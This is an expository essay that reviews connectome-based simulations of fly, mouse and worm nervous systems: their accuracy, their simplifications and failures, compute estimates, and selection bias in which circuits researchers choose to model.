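Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated a fruit fly's brain from its connectome, a map of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same rules:

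1. When a neuron fires, it changes the input to each neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The change is positive or negative, depending on the transmitter that the sending neuron probably uses.
2. This input fades over about 5 milliseconds. Meanwhile it pushes the receiving neuron's voltage away from its resting level of −52 millivolts, and the voltage drifts back over about 20 milliseconds.
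3. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

The researchers took the other numbers from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275. With these settings, a single spike from one neuron is enough to make another fire only if the two neurons share about 160 synapses. The model leaves out the cells' shapes, direct electrical connections, neuromodulators and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated.

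In the main test, the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with the strengths shuffled. The model also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding.

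The researchers could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. That figure somewhat overstates how good the model is, because many of the predictions were easy. In 106 of the tests, the researchers used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. Only 14 types made it move. The model identified 10 of these and wrongly included one other, so it was right 95% of the time, but a model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right on 84% of the remaining predictions.

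The model's errors show which simplifications matter. Activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons have no background activity to silence. It also fails for a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides.

The simulation needs about ten FLOPs per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or around 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in total. Running the same equations for 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. However, success with a fly's feeding reflex is weak evidence that these equations would be enough for human thought.

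Other researchers have since used the model to identify circuits that make flies stop walking, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extended the model by applying its equations and settings, unchanged, to a connectome that includes the nerve cord, and connected the result to a simulated body.

*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds learning, but this required components that came from neither the connectome nor the original model. It also reversed the effect of 44 neurons in the fly's smell system, partly because the model can't represent electrical connections. With these changes and a different rule for weak connections, the model fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from the original study, partly reproduced 3 and failed to reproduce 2.

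Errors in the wiring map are another problem. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading can differ about as much as two flies do, and that such differences break trained models of the circuit.

### A fly's visual system trained to detect motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used training to fill in what the wiring diagram lacks. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share their settings, which leaves only 734 adjustable numbers. The researchers trained 50 versions to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, without recordings of neurons.

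They then compared the network's activity with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median prediction of the trained networks was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the best single network was right for 30. The networks also identified the two main families of motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5.

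Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the real wiring and random settings predicted the light preferences well but not the motion preferences. Trained networks based only on which cell types connect, not on the detailed wiring, predicted activity poorly.

Training didn't always find the fly's solution. The best group of networks gave the wrong response for a cell type called Tm4. In some other networks, cells that should prefer upward motion preferred downward motion, yet these networks' average error on the task was less than 0.4% higher than that of the networks with the correct preference.

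The researchers treated nearly every cell as a point neuron. The exception was CT1, a huge cell that spans the whole visual area and whose branches work largely independently. They gave it a separate compartment for each of 721 columns in two layers, about 1,440 in all. Counting CT1 as a single unit would greatly underestimate its work, but a model can reserve this detail for the neurons that need it, as the treatment of the other cells shows.

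Sparse wiring may help to explain why the method works, because a network with fewer connections has fewer ways to do the task. In artificial networks that recognise digits, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity from the wiring and the task alone. The typical correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did.

### Predicting the mouse visual cortex

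No comparable model exists for the mammalian cortex, but artificial neural networks can predict how its neurons respond. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on about 900 minutes of recordings from some 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching videos. They then froze its shared core and fitted the remaining parts to new mice, so that it could predict each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size.

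The researchers measured accuracy as a correlation, adjusted for the variability that no model could predict from the video. In one extensively mapped mouse, the median across neurons was 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the recording session. Squaring these correlations gives the share of explainable variance the network captured for a typical neuron, about 34 to 58%. Explainable variance is the part that repeats when the mouse sees the same video again.

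The model also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on. After training on only 16 minutes of natural video from each new mouse, it predicted responses to drifting striped patches with a median correlation above 0.55, or at least 30% of the explainable variance. For the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned to orientation, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4° of the measured angle.

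The network fails to account for between 42 and 66% of the explainable variance in the mapped mouse. The recordings captured only six or seven images per second, so they can't show whether the network would predict the timing of individual spikes.

### Predicting activity and doing the job

Even a perfect prediction of the activity of the mouse's neurons would not show that the network could do what those neurons do for the mouse. The mice in these experiments watched videos without performing a task. The network also receives the animal's running speed and pupil size as inputs, whereas a mouse's brain has to control them.

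A model can also predict a neuron's response accurately while missing the most important signal. Suppose the response is ten times the brightness of the scene plus a signal that a predator is near, and that brightness and the predator signal are independent and have equal variance. A model that tracks only brightness explains 100/101 of the variance in the response, or about 99%, but an animal that relied on the model's output would never notice the predator.

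A model can also perform a task without matching the real circuit, as with the fly networks that detect motion using cells tuned to the wrong direction. These networks would be poor models of a fly, but a machine could use them. For an estimate like Carlsmith's, which concerns task performance, a model that performs the task is better evidence than one that predicts recordings.

Errors also accumulate differently. A model that predicts recordings gets the true video and the animal's true movements at every step, so one mistake need not affect the next prediction. When a model controls a body, its actions change what it sees next, so a wrong turn makes its later inputs wrong too.

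### Why is the worm so hard?

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to simulate because it has roughly 6,702 synapses, thousands of times fewer than a fly, according to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). Researchers have built several models of it, but each covers only part of what the worm does.

BAAIWorm is one of the most complete models of the worm. It combines detailed, branching model neurons with a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. It can reproduce the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical, but a real worm also mates, lays eggs, sleeps and learns which smells to avoid. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of a specific kind of behaviour, not a complete digital copy of the worm's nervous system.

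One explanation is that the wiring diagram leaves out too many parameters. It shows where synapses are, but not how strong each one is, whether it excites or inhibits, or which ion channels each neuron has. These parameters matter even in a small circuit, since most settings of the three-neuron lobster models failed although the wiring was known. Researchers can fit the missing parameters to recordings, and *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* cites work that did this for the worm. But many settings may fit the same recordings and then behave differently in new situations.

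Another explanation is chemical signalling outside synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how others responded. The wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides that reach cells they don't touch. Shiu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect their own model to fail in circuits with a lot of such signalling.

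The model neurons may also be too simple. Most worm neurons signal through graded changes in voltage rather than ordinary spikes. In 2012, Michael Hendricks and colleagues also found that different parts of a single worm neuron can be active separately. With so few cells, the worm may need each one to do several jobs. Experiments have not determined how much each of these problems contributes, and BAAIWorm's limits suggest that more detailed neurons alone don't solve them.

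Of these explanations, chemical signals and more complex neurons would raise estimates of the brain's computation, while missing numbers would only make a model harder to build. But a lack of computing power has not held back worm simulation. If each of the 302 neurons had 100 compartments, each as demanding as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the total would be about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what a single V100 chip can do.

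### Which circuits researchers choose

The successful models are of circuits that researchers already understood well. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because the map contained both the taste neurons and the motor neurons. Many other circuits continued into the nerve cord, which the map did not cover. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection because earlier work had shown what many of the cells do. The lobster's ganglion has few neurons and a clear rhythm, and the locust's collision detector is large enough to record from repeatedly.

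Researchers can recognise a success only if they know what the circuit is supposed to do. Even if simple models worked everywhere, there would be few known successes in circuits whose function is unclear. The shortage of successes in those circuits is therefore weak evidence against simple models.

But the circuits that are easiest to understand may also be the easiest to simplify. Suppose simple models work for 90% of reflex-like circuits and 20% of others, but researchers can test only the reflex-like ones. They would see the same 90% success rate as if simple models worked for 90% of all circuits. Researchers are also less likely to publish models that fail, which would raise the apparent success rate further.

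How well the fly results generalise depends partly on how separate the brain's circuits are. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that stimulating one small group of neurons has little effect on the rest. If that is true of real flies, a modeller could study the brain one circuit at a time. Other analyses find short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could let distant circuits interfere with one another. According to the effectome paper, researchers need to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out how far signals spread.

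In a fairer test, researchers would choose circuits at random and record their predictions before doing the experiments. The closest example is the test of 106 cell types by Shiu and colleagues, who included every type they could control with light and find in the map. But all the cells came from the fly's main feeding region, and the only behaviour they tested was whether the proboscis moved.
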